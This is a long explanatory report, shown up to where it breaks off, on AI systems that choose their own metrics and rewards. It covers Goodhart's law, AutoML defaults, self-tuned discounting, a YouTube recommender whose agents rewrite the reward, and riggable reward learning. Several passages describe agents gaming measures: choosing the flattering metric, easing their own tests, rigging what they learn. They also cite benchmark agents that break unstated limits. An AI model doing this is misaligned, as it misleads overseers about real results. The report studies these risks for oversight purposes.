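# Risks when an AI system chooses which outcomes it will measure and condition on

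## What does it mean for an AI system to choose what it measures?

An AI system that pursues a goal needs some way to measure how well it is doing. For most of the history of machine learning, people chose that measure. An engineer decided, for example, that a spam filter should make few mistakes on a set of sorted emails, and the training procedure adjusted the filter accordingly. Some newer systems make part of that decision themselves. Software that builds models automatically can select the inputs a model will use. An agent built on a language model (a program that plans, calls tools and carries out tasks with many steps) may receive an instruction as loose as "solve the customers' problems" and have to decide what counts as solving them. In this report, a system "chooses" a measure when its computation determines something a person would otherwise have decided, which implies nothing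 about whether the system has intentions.

The danger is that a system does well on its own measure and badly on what people wanted, while the people see only the score. But people also choose bad measures, sometimes with serious consequences, so a fair comparison should count both the system's mistakes and theirs.

### What counts as success, and what sets off an action

Suppose a company uses an AI agent for customer support. The *target* is the outcome the people responsible want, whether or not anyone can measure it. In this case, they want customers' problems to be solved. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target, such as whether customers stop replying after an answer. The proxy becomes a *metric* when the agent computes it as a number, such as the share of tickets with no reply within 72 hours, and uses that number to judge its work. A *feature* is an input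 to a decision, like the length of a customer's message. A *detector* is a rule or model that determines whether a condition holds, for example whether a customer is angry. A *trigger* is a condition that makes the system act or call a person, as when a customer's anger makes the agent bring in a human.

*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* explains that people use proxies because whoever builds a measure has limited time and resources, and because information about long-term outcomes arrives too late to use. The support desk would like to know whether a fix still works next month, but it has to judge the ticket this week.

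An AI system can choose which metrics it counts as success and, separately, which features, detectors and triggers it conditions its actions on. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) calls part of the second choice the "activation problem", which is deciding whether an agent should do anything now, and if so whether to act, ask, wait or hand over. In the paper's example, a personal assistant detects a critical warning from work, a burst of family messages about a school event and a health alert within a short interval. It has noticed everything, but nothing in the signals themselves determines which should come first. The paper is theoretical and has no experiments, but the example shows how an agent could have a sound idea of success and still interrupt at the wrong moment.

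Either choice can go wrong while the other is fine, but the two also affect each other. If the support agent hands angry customers to a human only when they swear, fewer conversations continue with a human, more of them stop, and the 72-hour metric goes up.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking the thing it measured once people steer by it. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975. As *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts, central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets, and in most cases the relationship between the chosen measure and inflation then broke down. The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is the number people aim at, which in the vocabulary above is the metric.)

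The usual explanation is that people react. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* cites Strathern's own case, universities, where researchers who know that their livelihood depends on measurable output change how they work to suit the count. A machine-learning system can produce the same effect with nobody reacting to anything, because picking the highest score is enough. Write a policy's score on the metric as

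M = G + D

where G is how well the policy does on the target and D is the gap between metric and target. Selecting the policy with the highest M rewards a high G, and it rewards a high D at exactly the same rate.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the harm from optimising a metric depends on how often very large gaps occur between the metric and the goal. They separate a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Earlier formal work had assumed that the goal and the gap vary independently. This is doubtful for a support desk, where a bad answer may both leave the problem unsolved and make the customer give up. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. They find that dependence does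 not change the nature of the effect when extreme values of both quantities are rare, and they construct a case of over-optimisation when extreme gaps are common.

So the law describes a tendency that depends on conditions. In an interview published by the University of Bonn (2023), a researcher on the subject makes the same point about institutions, saying that pressure pushes a measure away from its goal but does not necessarily make it useless. A firm whose internal indicators led it to make unusable products would not survive in the market, and its managers know this. An agent that sets its own metric faces that kind of discipline only if somebody checks something besides the metric.

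### A worked example

The following case and its figures are invented. A company tells its support agent to solve customers' problems, and the agent chooses "no reply within 72 hours" as its metric. The agent then compares two policies for answering 1,000 tickets.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (the target) | 700 | 550 |
| Customers silent for 72 hours (the metric) | 750 | 880 |
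| Gap | 50 | 330 |

An agent that follows its metric will adopt B, which scores higher on the metric (88% versus 75%) but lower on the target (55% versus 70%).

The gap row explains the reversal. Policy B solves only 550 problems, so at least 330 of its 880 silent customers still had a problem when they left. Policy A leaves 300 problems unsolved in total, so B must have more customers who are silent but still have a problem. This can happen without the agent deceiving anyone. Perhaps B sends long answers full of links, or asks people to start again with a new form.

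Silence is a plausible proxy for a solved problem. A manager who checked the metric while the agent was running policy A would have found a silence rate of 75% and a solution rate of 70%, and might reasonably have approved the metric. That check, though correct for policy A, would have been no use for judging the metric under policy B, because the relation between silence and solved problems depends on the policy as well as on the customers.

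Companies already use rules like this one, though people wrote them. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* explains that the software company Intercom charges $0.99 for an "assumed resolution" when a customer leaves after an answer from its support agent, Fin, without asking for more help. This includes frustrated customers, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a human. Intercom deducts the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation. Zendesk, another support-software company, introduced pricing in August 2024 that counted some automatic replies as resolutions if nobody answered for 72 hours. For its conversation bots, Zendesk also required an AI evaluation to confirm that the reply had been relevant, so the metric depended partly on a detector.

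Research on service chats suggests why such rules are hard to get right. Customers sometimes leave without saying so, which *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) treats as a key source of uncertainty in measuring customers' experience. *What You Say Versus When You Say It* (Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov, 2026) points out that closing a conversation too early brings people back at a cost, while closing it too late wastes staff time.

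### Four degrees of delegation

How much of the choice a system makes can vary a good deal. Four degrees are worth keeping apart.

1. People fix the metric. The company writes "no reply within 72 hours" into the software, and the agent can only try to score well on it.
2. The system picks from a list. Managers approve three metrics (silence, a customer's confirmation, no repeat ticket within a month) and the agent selects one.
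3. The system derives a metric from a description. It receives the sentence "solve customers' problems" and works out a measure. The invented agent above is at this degree.
4. The system revises its metric after seeing results. It starts with customers' confirmations, finds the figure low, and changes to silence.

When the system picks a metric from a list, a person has at least seen every option. When it derives the metric from a description, the description has to include everything people care about, and descriptions usually leave most of it out. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday digital work, gives an idea of how much there is to include. It breaks each user's request into the conditions that an acceptable result must meet, with an average of 7.6 per request. For a flat search, these include that every monthly cost recomputes exactly and stays under its cap, and that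 the property's own listing page supports each quoted rent. A single measure such as silence would catch few of these conditions. When the benchmark's checker cannot open a page that an agent cites, it records the claim as unverified, whereas the 72-hour rule counts missing evidence as success.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reaches a similar view through a practical method for estimating whether an agent has succeeded. The method defines success for each kind of task in the prompt, because a language model may otherwise make wrong assumptions about what the user wants. For example, some users of a coding agent consider clean, well-documented code part of success, while others consider it irrelevant.

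*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents do with such gaps. It starts with full specifications for 48 tasks with checkable outcomes, then blurs or removes one part at a time. The study ran five models in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and tools), for 20,160 runs in all. Agents completed 77.0% of tasks with full instructions, but only 13.8% when the goal or the completion requirement was missing. Part of that drop comes from agents that sensibly asked what was wanted, because nobody in the experiment replied. Substituting the same systems' fully specified results for those runs raises the estimate to 38.0%, about half the rate with full instructions. Across the underspecified conditions, agents in three of the four harnesses asked in only roughly a tenth of runs.

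The result for missing constraints is more worrying. When the instructions left out the limits on what an agent might do, completion stood at 77.5%, slightly higher than with full instructions, and every one of the completed runs broke the unstated limits. It is a harsh test, since the agents had no way of knowing some of the rules. They were also not writing metrics, so the evidence about derived metrics is indirect. Still, an agent that built its metric from the same thin description would have had no reason to include the missing limits, and "task completed" would have looked as healthy as ever. (What language models write when someone does ask them for a metric is a subject of its own.)

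Revising a metric after the fact adds a different problem, because the score can improve without any change in the work. People also revise metrics this way. In May 2026, Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) split resolutions into "contained" ones, which the agent handled without human involvement or follow-up, and "verified" ones, where further signals confirmed a satisfactory outcome. The old resolution rate had only verified cases in the numerator, while the new rate has both. In an invented example of 1,000 conversations, with 350 verified and 250 contained, the rate rises from 35% to 60% even though every customer is treated as before. Zendesk announced the change, warned that rates might rise, continued to bill only for verified cases and stopped charging for the automatic triage replies. It also recalculated up to two years of past conversations under the new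 definitions to make old and new figures comparable. An agent that revises its own metric in the middle of a task may take none of these steps.

### When people chose the measure

A higher degree of delegation does not mean a worse metric. One of the clearest cases of a harmful proxy comes from the first degree, where people made every choice. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, October 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to find patients for "high-risk care management", which offers extra nursing attention and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year.

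The target was medical need, and the manufacturer used cost as the proxy, training the software to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The features came from insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, medications, past costs) and excluded race. The two triggers were a score above the 97th percentile, which automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th, which sent the case to the patient's doctor for consideration.

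Cost seemed a reasonable choice because sicker people cost more on average, the programme was partly meant to save money, and much of the industry, including academic groups and public agencies, also used it. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, for reasons that probably include barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

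Obermeyer and colleagues could show this because they had the program's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other laboratory measures also indicated that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. This evidence matters because a count of diagnoses is itself a proxy that depends on who gets to see a doctor. An audit using cost, the program's own metric, would have found the program fair, since Black patients at the median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

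To estimate the harm, the researchers simulated a correction that replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically flagged for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. For a more practical comparison, the researchers trained new models on the same hospital's data, again without race as a feature. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Leaving race out of the features did not prevent the disparity, because the problem was the choice of what to predict.

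Human review corrected only a little of this. Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black. In a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each band of risk score, the share was 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

Changing the proxy did far more to reduce the bias. After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. Together they then had the program predict an index that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. The repair depended on outsiders having health data to compare with the score, and on a company that had chosen cost as the proxy, could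 be held accountable for that choice and could change it.

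## What do AutoML and self-tuning systems choose for themselves?

In the health-care case, people chose the quantity to predict. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software does much of the work that follows such a choice. For example, a hospital can upload a table of patient records, name the column it wants to predict, and get back a trained model without anyone choosing the type of model or its inputs. Sometimes the software also chooses the metric because the user left a field blank.

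### The AutoML loop

Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Fairness be Automated?*, describe the basic arrangement. The user supplies a dataset and an evaluation metric, and the system returns a *pipeline* (the whole chain of steps from raw data to prediction) that scores well on that metric. The search usually goes like this:

1. The software's developers define a search space, which lists the ways of cleaning data, the methods of selecting features, the learning algorithms and the settings that a pipeline may combine.
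2. The system draws a candidate from that space. It may do so at random, or use earlier scores to guess which candidates are worth trying.
3. It trains the candidate on one part of the data and scores it on another part, the validation set.
4. It repeats this until the time or money runs out, and keeps the candidate with the best validation score.
5. It scores the winner once more on a test set, which is held-out data that played no part in the search.

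In symbols, the system looks for the algorithm A and settings λ that minimise

(1/k) · Σ L(A with settings λ, training part i, validation part i)

where the sum runs over k ways of splitting the data and L is the metric written as a cost. The search varies only A and λ. L stays put throughout, so as far as success is concerned ordinary AutoML belongs to the first degree of delegation, in which people fix the metric.

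The fifth step is there because the winning validation score is usually too high. Some candidates score well partly by luck, and picking the highest score favours those candidates (a selection effect). Weerts and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, a model that satisfies a fairness limit on the validation data may violate it on the test data or in use.

| Choice | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|
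| The problem, and the column to predict | The user |
| The metric | The user, or a default |
| The columns on offer | The user |
| The columns the model uses | The search |
| The algorithms and settings on offer | The software's developers |
| The algorithm and settings used | The search |
| The probability above which the model flags a case | Often a default of 50% |
| Whether to put the model to work | The user |

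### What a default metric can do

In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, a search over ordinary classifiers ranks them by accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, unless the user specifies another metric. Suppose a hypothetical hospital has 10,000 patients, 100 of whom develop a dangerous infection, and two candidate models.

| | Never flags anyone | Flags 380 patients |
|---|---|---|
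| Infections caught | 0 | 80 |
| Infections missed | 100 | 20 |
| False alarms | 0 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 96.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 88.5% |

A search that maximizes accuracy selects the model that never flags anyone, even though that model is useless. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of infected patients flagged and the share of healthy patients not flagged, ranks the models in the opposite order.

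Accuracy and balanced accuracy each build in a weight for how bad a missed infection is compared with a false alarm, so balanced accuracy is not automatically the correct metric. If a missed infection is c times as bad as a false alarm, the first model does as much harm as 100c false alarms and the second as much as 20c + 300, so the second is better whenever c is above 3.75. Using accuracy amounts to setting c to 1, while using balanced accuracy amounts to setting it to 99, because there are 99 healthy patients for every infected one. The right value depends on what a false alarm does to a patient and to a busy ward, and the table of records doesn't include it.

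The same number, c, should also set the threshold for flagging a patient. If a model gives a patient probability p of infection, flagging is worthwhile when p · c is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 1/(1 + c). This threshold is 50%, the usual default, when c is 1, but it falls to about 5% when c is 20. A model left at the default would then not flag a patient with a 30% chance of infection.

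People who build models by hand make this mistake too, but they are perhaps more likely to notice it, because they often look at a few of the model's predictions and would see a column of zeros. Weerts and colleagues expect "automation bias" to make the problem worse, because users may assume that the software has found the right objective as well as the best model. They suggest adding friction so that users have to think before accepting the software's suggestion. For the metric, the software could simply require the user to enter a value for c before it starts.

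### How a search picks features

Feature selection methods fall into three families. *Filter* methods score each column against the outcome before training any model, for instance by correlation, and keep the highest-scoring columns. They take little compute, but they can miss columns that matter only in combination. *Wrapper* methods train a model on different subsets of columns and keep the subset with the best validation score. Thirty columns have about a billion subsets, so a wrapper normally adds the most helpful column each round, which takes at most 465 training runs. *Embedded* methods select columns during training itself. The lasso, a form of regression, penalizes large coefficients in a way that pushes the weaker ones to exactly zero, which removes their columns from the model.

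Filters, wrappers and the lasso all select columns by how much they help to predict the recorded outcome. Suppose the hospital's table includes the hour at which a patient first received the antibiotic for this infection, which staff fill in after the diagnosis. A filter will find a near-perfect correlation, a wrapper's validation score will jump, and the lasso will give the column a large coefficient. On the ward, the column will still be empty when a warning would help. The test set will not expose this problem, because it comes from the same finished records, in which the column is already filled in.

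Weerts and colleagues think AutoML can prevent one kind of leak, where test cases end up in the training data, because the software can split the data correctly every time. The leak from the antibiotic column is harder to prevent, since somebody has to know when staff fill it in. Weerts and colleagues note that asking where the data came from can reveal such leaks, and that an automated workflow may tempt people to take the data as given.

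A search can also keep a feature that stands in for a protected attribute. In another invented case, a lender trains a model on its loan officers' past decisions. The officers approved 40% of applicants from one ethnic group and 60% of everyone else, wherever they lived. That group makes up 80% of applicants in the north of the city and 20% in the south, so the officers approved 44% of applicants in the north and 56% in the south. If the lender deletes the ethnicity column, a search may well keep postcode because it still predicts approval, even though it had no influence on the officers. The model can then reproduce their bias without using a column that anyone would object to.

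### How much of fairness can software handle?

Researchers have built AutoML systems that include a fairness metric in the search, either as a limit that every candidate must satisfy or as a second objective alongside accuracy. In the lender's case, the choice of metric determines whether a model that copied the officers' decisions would be accepted. *Demographic parity* requires the same approval rate in each group, so it would rule the model out. *Equalised odds* requires the same rates of true and false positives in each group. A perfect copy would have no errors in either group, so it would pass even though the 20-point gap would remain. Weerts and colleagues therefore class equalised odds among the metrics that preserve the status quo.

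Satisfying a fairness metric can also do little or no good. An employer can equalise the interview rates of men and women by inviting the least qualified women, few of whom will get any further. A system can equalise false-positive rates by raising the rate of the better-off group, which helps nobody. Weerts and colleagues think that a search that also rewards accuracy is unlikely to produce solutions this extreme, but that subtler versions could be hard to detect.

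They do think software can take over many tasks. It can run the evaluation properly, warn the user when a group is too small to support a conclusion, and flag large differences in outcome rates between groups. It can also map the trade-off between accuracy and a given fairness metric, so that people can see what each model gives up before choosing one. In one study they review, ordinary algorithms with well-tuned settings were at least as fair as algorithms designed for fairness.

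The rest depends on knowledge from outside the dataset: which groups are at risk, which metric suits the case, and whether the label measures the right thing. Arrest records capture only some crime and may reflect biased policing, and the size of these errors cannot be measured from the records alone. The choice of problem comes before any of this. A municipality could use machine learning to look for benefit fraud, or to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. Weerts and colleagues conclude that "fairness cannot be automated".

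This is an argument backed by a literature review, and the experimental evidence on fairness-aware AutoML is limited because studies typically used one to four datasets. The argument also concerns software that takes a table and a metric. A language model can read a description of the lender's business and at least suggest that the use of postcode needs checking. That weakens the claim that a system has no access to context, though somebody still has to judge whether the suggestion is right.

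### Systems that tune their own time horizon

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives rewards such as points in a game, and adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. How much a distant reward should count is a choice. The usual method is to multiply a reward k steps away by γ^k, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 50 steps away has a weight of 0.605. If γ is 0.9, the weight is 0.005, and the agent practically ignores the reward.

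The discount factor, γ, is part of what the agent maximises, but people rarely care about it beyond its effect on the game score. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) note in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* that agents often learn better with a somewhat short-sighted discount, especially early on, even when the task requires planning far ahead. Their method lets the agent adjust γ as it plays.

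The agent first updates its policy on a stretch of play, using its current γ. It then measures the updated policy on the next stretch with a second discount factor, γ′, which people chose and which stays fixed. Both steps are differentiable, so the algorithm can work out how a slightly different γ would have changed that measurement:

dJ′/dγ = (∂J′/∂θ′) · (dθ′/dγ)

Here θ′ is the agent's updated parameters and J′ is its performance under γ′. The first factor on the right is the effect of what the agent learned on its performance, and the second is the effect of γ on what it learned. The algorithm moves γ a small step in the direction that raises J′, then repeats.

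Xu and colleagues tested this on 57 Atari games, with scores scaled so that 100% is human level. In games that began from positions reached by human players, self-tuning raised the median score from 144% to 233% with γ′ at 0.99, and from 212% to 268% with γ′ at 0.995. Much of the difference between the two baselines came from people raising the ordinary agent's fixed discount by hand from 0.99 to 0.995. The self-tuned agent also did better with the larger γ′, which gives more weight to distant rewards, so the value people chose for γ′ still affected the score after the agent began tuning its own discount.

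Later systems tuned more of the learning process. *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2020) extends the method to every differentiable setting in the agent's loss function and evaluates the results with a fixed loss. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020), a neural network computes the agent's learning target, and an outer loss again evaluates the result.

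The method relies on the evaluation being independent of the γ it is used to tune. *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre, 2022) found that in common versions it was not. To evaluate a policy under γ′, the algorithm needs an estimate of future rewards, which it gets from a *critic*, a network trained to predict them. Researchers usually reused the agent's own critic, which had learned under the self-tuned γ. When γ is too low, that critic undervalues distant rewards, so the evaluation favours short-sighted policies and pushes γ lower still.

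In a toy task built to be sensitive to the discount, agents with a single critic started with γ at 0.95, never raised it, and settled on a short-sighted policy. Agents with a second critic, trained under the fixed γ′, raised γ and solved the task. In the more complex game of Snake, where γ started at 0.8, both versions eventually reached the maximum score, but the one with the second critic got there faster. Bonnet and colleagues chose these low starting values to make the bias visible, so the experiments show that the failure can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. Although γ′ was fixed as intended, the agent's choice of γ still affected its evaluation through the first critic, which nobody had thought of as part of the measure.

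### Systems that learn what to predict

Most reinforcement-learning agents choose actions with the help of a prediction, usually of the total reward they can expect from a given position. Researchers chose that prediction target long ago. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) instead lets a learning process decide what to predict. The agent outputs 30 numbers for each position with no assigned meaning, and a learned update rule determines what they come to represent. The process trains many agents with the rule, measures how much reward they collect, and adjusts the rule so that later agents collect more.

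In simple grid worlds, the numbers came to encode something close to expected reward, so the process had produced its own version of the idea people already used. Letting the process choose what to predict also mattered, since a version that had to use the standard prediction did much worse on the training tasks.

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for an article in *Nature*, describes a much larger version. A neural network, the meta-network, defines the loss function for both the agent's policy and its predictions, some of which again have no preset meaning. A rule learned on 57 Atari games also worked well on other games, and adding harder training environments produced a stronger rule. On several challenging benchmarks, the learned rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms, which human experts had designed. The predictions tracked, among other things,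 upcoming large rewards and how undecided the agent's policy would soon be.

The reward still came from each environment, and the process kept whatever rule led agents to collect more of it. The system therefore chose what to predict and how to learn, while the environment defined success. This makes oversight harder because nobody can look up what the predictions mean, and researchers had to study them after training to find out what they tracked. An engineer who selects "expected reward" can at least write down the reason in advance.

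### A recommender that rewrites its own reward

The choice of reward is much harder to check on a video site than in an Atari game, because the site has no equivalent of the game's score to show whether people are glad they watched. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at YouTube in which agents built on Google's Gemini models redesign the software that ranks videos.

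The agents may change the ranking model's optimiser (the procedure that adjusts its weights), its architecture, and its reward definition, which is the logic that turns clicks, watch time, survey answers and other signals into the label the model learns to predict. By changing the reward definition, they can change the model's objective. In the set-up that Wang and colleagues describe, they cannot redefine the "north star" business metrics used to judge whether a change was an improvement. In the paper's notation, Φ is the configuration, which includes the reward definition, and M stands for the north star metrics, which are outside Φ. The system searches for the Φ that maximises M(θ*(Φ)), where θ*(Φ) is the model trained under Φ.

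Changing the reward, unlike the other changes, prevents an agent from comparing old and new models by their error. If it changes only the architecture, both models predict the same label and their errors are comparable. Changing the reward changes the label, and a model that predicts only clicks will have a lower error than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction because its task is easier. An agent that ranked rewards by error would drift towards whatever was easiest to predict. Wang and colleagues therefore have their agent use a separate check that does not depend on the label, such as how well the model's predictions match which videos people watched for a long time.

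A reward change passes through these steps:

- An engineer gives the system an initial research idea.
- The offline agent queries user logs for patterns (for example, that shared videos have longer watch times), writes new reward logic and scores the resulting models with the separate check.
- The online agent ranks the candidates, trains the most promising, assigns live traffic to them and collects the north star metrics. Its prompt lists those metrics in order of importance, together with guardrails such as keeping a certain metric from rising by more than 1%.
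- An engineer reviews the results.

By this account, some YouTube users receive a candidate's recommendations before the final human review. One set of changes, to numerical settings within the reward, skipped the offline check and was tested only in live experiments. The guardrails that Wang and colleagues show are instructions in a prompt, so they work only if the language model follows them, unlike a limit in the code that releases traffic.

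The best-documented reward change multiplied the existing formula by a new factor for whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. It raised the main YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% (95% interval 0.02% to 0.08%) and the metric for that part of the site by 0.17%. These are small gains on a very large site, but on average the agents' improvements beat 64% of the previous six months' manual launches on the YouTube-wide metric and 73% on the local one. In two weeks, the agents also found four reward settings that improved both metrics, which engineers had spent months trying to do without success.

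These results are good evidence that the agents can choose a reward that serves the north star metrics better than the engineers' choice did, but weaker evidence that users are more satisfied. Wang and colleagues name satisfaction as the real goal and concede that nobody can observe it directly, but in their abstract they describe rewards that target long-term engagement. They do not name the north star metrics. If those metrics mainly measure engagement, a reward for active engagement could raise them whether or not people were more satisfied, which would be Goodhart's law applied to the metrics themselves. Engineers who chose the reward by hand ran the same risk because they worked towards the same metrics, but they ran at most about ten experiments a week. The agents run on the order of 100 a week and use no engineering hours per experiment.

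That speed also makes the final review more important. If 100 changes with no effect went to live tests, two or three would show a statistically significant gain on any given metric by chance. A reviewer who sees only the changes that showed a gain needs to know how many the system tried.

Other designs leave people with less to do. *EvoRec* (2026) presents a framework in which four agents revise a recommender and their own library of methods "without human intervention". The system in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) opens more to editing. One agent rewrites an optimisation program, and another rewrites both agents' instructions, including its own. The program's source files include the training logic and the evaluation protocol, and Yu and colleagues describe all of the system's inputs as editable. They report better results than human-designed programs on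 three kinds of optimisation problem, and nothing in those results suggests that the agents tampered with the tests. But agents in such a system could raise a low score by making the test easier, which would not help the people who wanted a better program.

EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) recall Jürgen Schmidhuber's later criticism that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted its output and pruned the rules that led nowhere. Schmidhuber saw this as a limitation because the program could not judge its own progress. The dependence was also a safeguard of a kind, because Lenat kept control of how progress was measured.

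## How does choosing the measure differ from optimising a fixed one?

When people fix the measure, a system can raise its score only by changing what it does. An ordinary optimiser looks for the policy π with the highest score m(π) on a fixed measure m. A system that also chooses the measure looks for the pair of π and m with the highest m(π), so it can raise its score by changing m, even if every customer gets the same service.

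Optimising a fixed measure already carries risks. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model a line of agents in which each generation produces variants of itself, keeps the one that an evaluator ranks highest, and learns further from it. They prove that if the evaluator's target is the wrong behaviour, the agents approach it as fast as they would have approached the right one, and that producing more variants only speeds this up. The measured error shrinks towards zero, while the true loss settles at a fixed amount above zero. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. An agent of limited ability, however, can use a modest proxy to improve on the status quo.

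In both models the measure stays the same, so an overseer who finds the error can correct it. A system that chooses its own measure can pick whichever one makes its results look good, influence the process by which it learns what people want, or avoid observations that would count against it.

### Picking the measure that looks best

The formula M = G + D, where G is how well a policy does on the target and D is the gap between metric and target, needs two additions when there are several measures and a limited amount of data:

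M_j = G + D_j + e_j

Here j labels the measure, D_j is that measure's gap, and e_j is luck. G has no label because the number of problems the support agent solves does not depend on how anyone counts them. Selecting a policy by its score on a fixed measure favours high G as well as high D, so it usually does some good. But if the policy is fixed and the measure is selected by its score, G is the same for every option, and the selection favours only a large gap and good luck. A high score is therefore no reason to think that the measure tracks the target well, and if anything is a reason to suspect that it does not.

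The luck is easy to calculate. Suppose the support agent changes its greeting, which makes no difference to anything, and tests the change on 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

Half of all false positives show an apparent worsening. If the agent looks only for apparent improvements, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%.

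The size of the best result is also predictable. If the agent computes 10 metrics that are pure noise, each with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, the highest will be 1.54 on average.

| Measures tried | Chance of at least one false positive | Average of the highest score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 |
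| 100 | 99% | 2.51 |

These figures assume that the metrics are independent, which is rarely true of a support desk. For example, customers who go silent also tend not to open another ticket. Correlation reduces the effect but does not remove it. If every pair of the 10 metrics has a correlation of 0.5, the average of the highest falls from 1.54 to 1.09.

People select measures in this way too. In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping outcome variables to reach statistical significance. They considered this a minor wrong, like jaywalking, until the three ran simulations suggesting it was closer to robbing a bank. *False-positive psychology* (2011), which reported those simulations, concluded that a researcher with this much freedom is often more likely to find false evidence of an effect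 than to find correctly that there is none.

Medical research has the same problem. *Hypothetico‐Deductive Reasoning in Direct Oral Anticoagulant Trial Meta‐Analyses* found between 2 and 67 statistical tests per review in reviews of trials of a class of blood thinners, with a median of 10. If the drugs make no difference and the tests are independent, ten tests give a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Only 2.2% of the reviews described any way of dealing with this risk. The 40% is not the probability that a published conclusion is wrong, since many of the effects may be real.

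An agent does not have to run many tests for the problem to arise. Suppose it looks over the week's conversations, notices few confirmations from customers, and computes only the silence rate. Had confirmations been common, it would have computed those instead. Its log then contains one test, but the result is inflated much as if it had run both and kept the better one. This matters for the usual statistical corrections, which need to know how many measures were in play. (How often AI agents report selectively in practice is a question for experiments.)

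Fresh data will expose luck, because e_j takes a new value each time, but it won't expose the gap. Suppose the support agent solves 70% of problems, and its three candidate metrics read 40% (customers' confirmations), 75% (silence for 72 hours) and 82% (no repeat ticket within a month). If the agent adopts the highest, another thousand tickets will produce about 82% again, which is still 12 points too high. Held-out data, the standard protection in AutoML, doesn't help here unless somebody has recorded which problems were really solved.

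### Influencing what the system learns

Some systems learn their measure from people instead of picking it from a list. If a system is already maximising its reward while it learns what the reward should be, its actions can affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows when this happens.

In their framework a *reward function* R assigns a score to each complete history h of actions and observations. A *learning process* ρ gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) that R is the right reward function after history h. Learning processes can have these properties:

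- *Uninfluenceable*: the right reward function is a fact about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. Formally, some rule η assigns reward functions to each possible environment μ, and P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h), where the sum runs over environments.
- *Unriggable*: the reward function that the agent ends up with is the same on average whatever policy it follows.
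- *Riggable*: some policies change that average.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but a process can be unriggable and still open to influence.

The running example is a child who asks a parent for career advice and adopts whatever the parent answers. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor one gives 1. The child can ask only one parent, and the kind of learning process depends on what the parents would say.

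| The parents' answers | Learning process | Why |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and are equally likely to say banker or doctor | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are 50:50 whoever the child asks, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent settles the career |
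| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | By asking the mother, the child gets the easy reward for certain |

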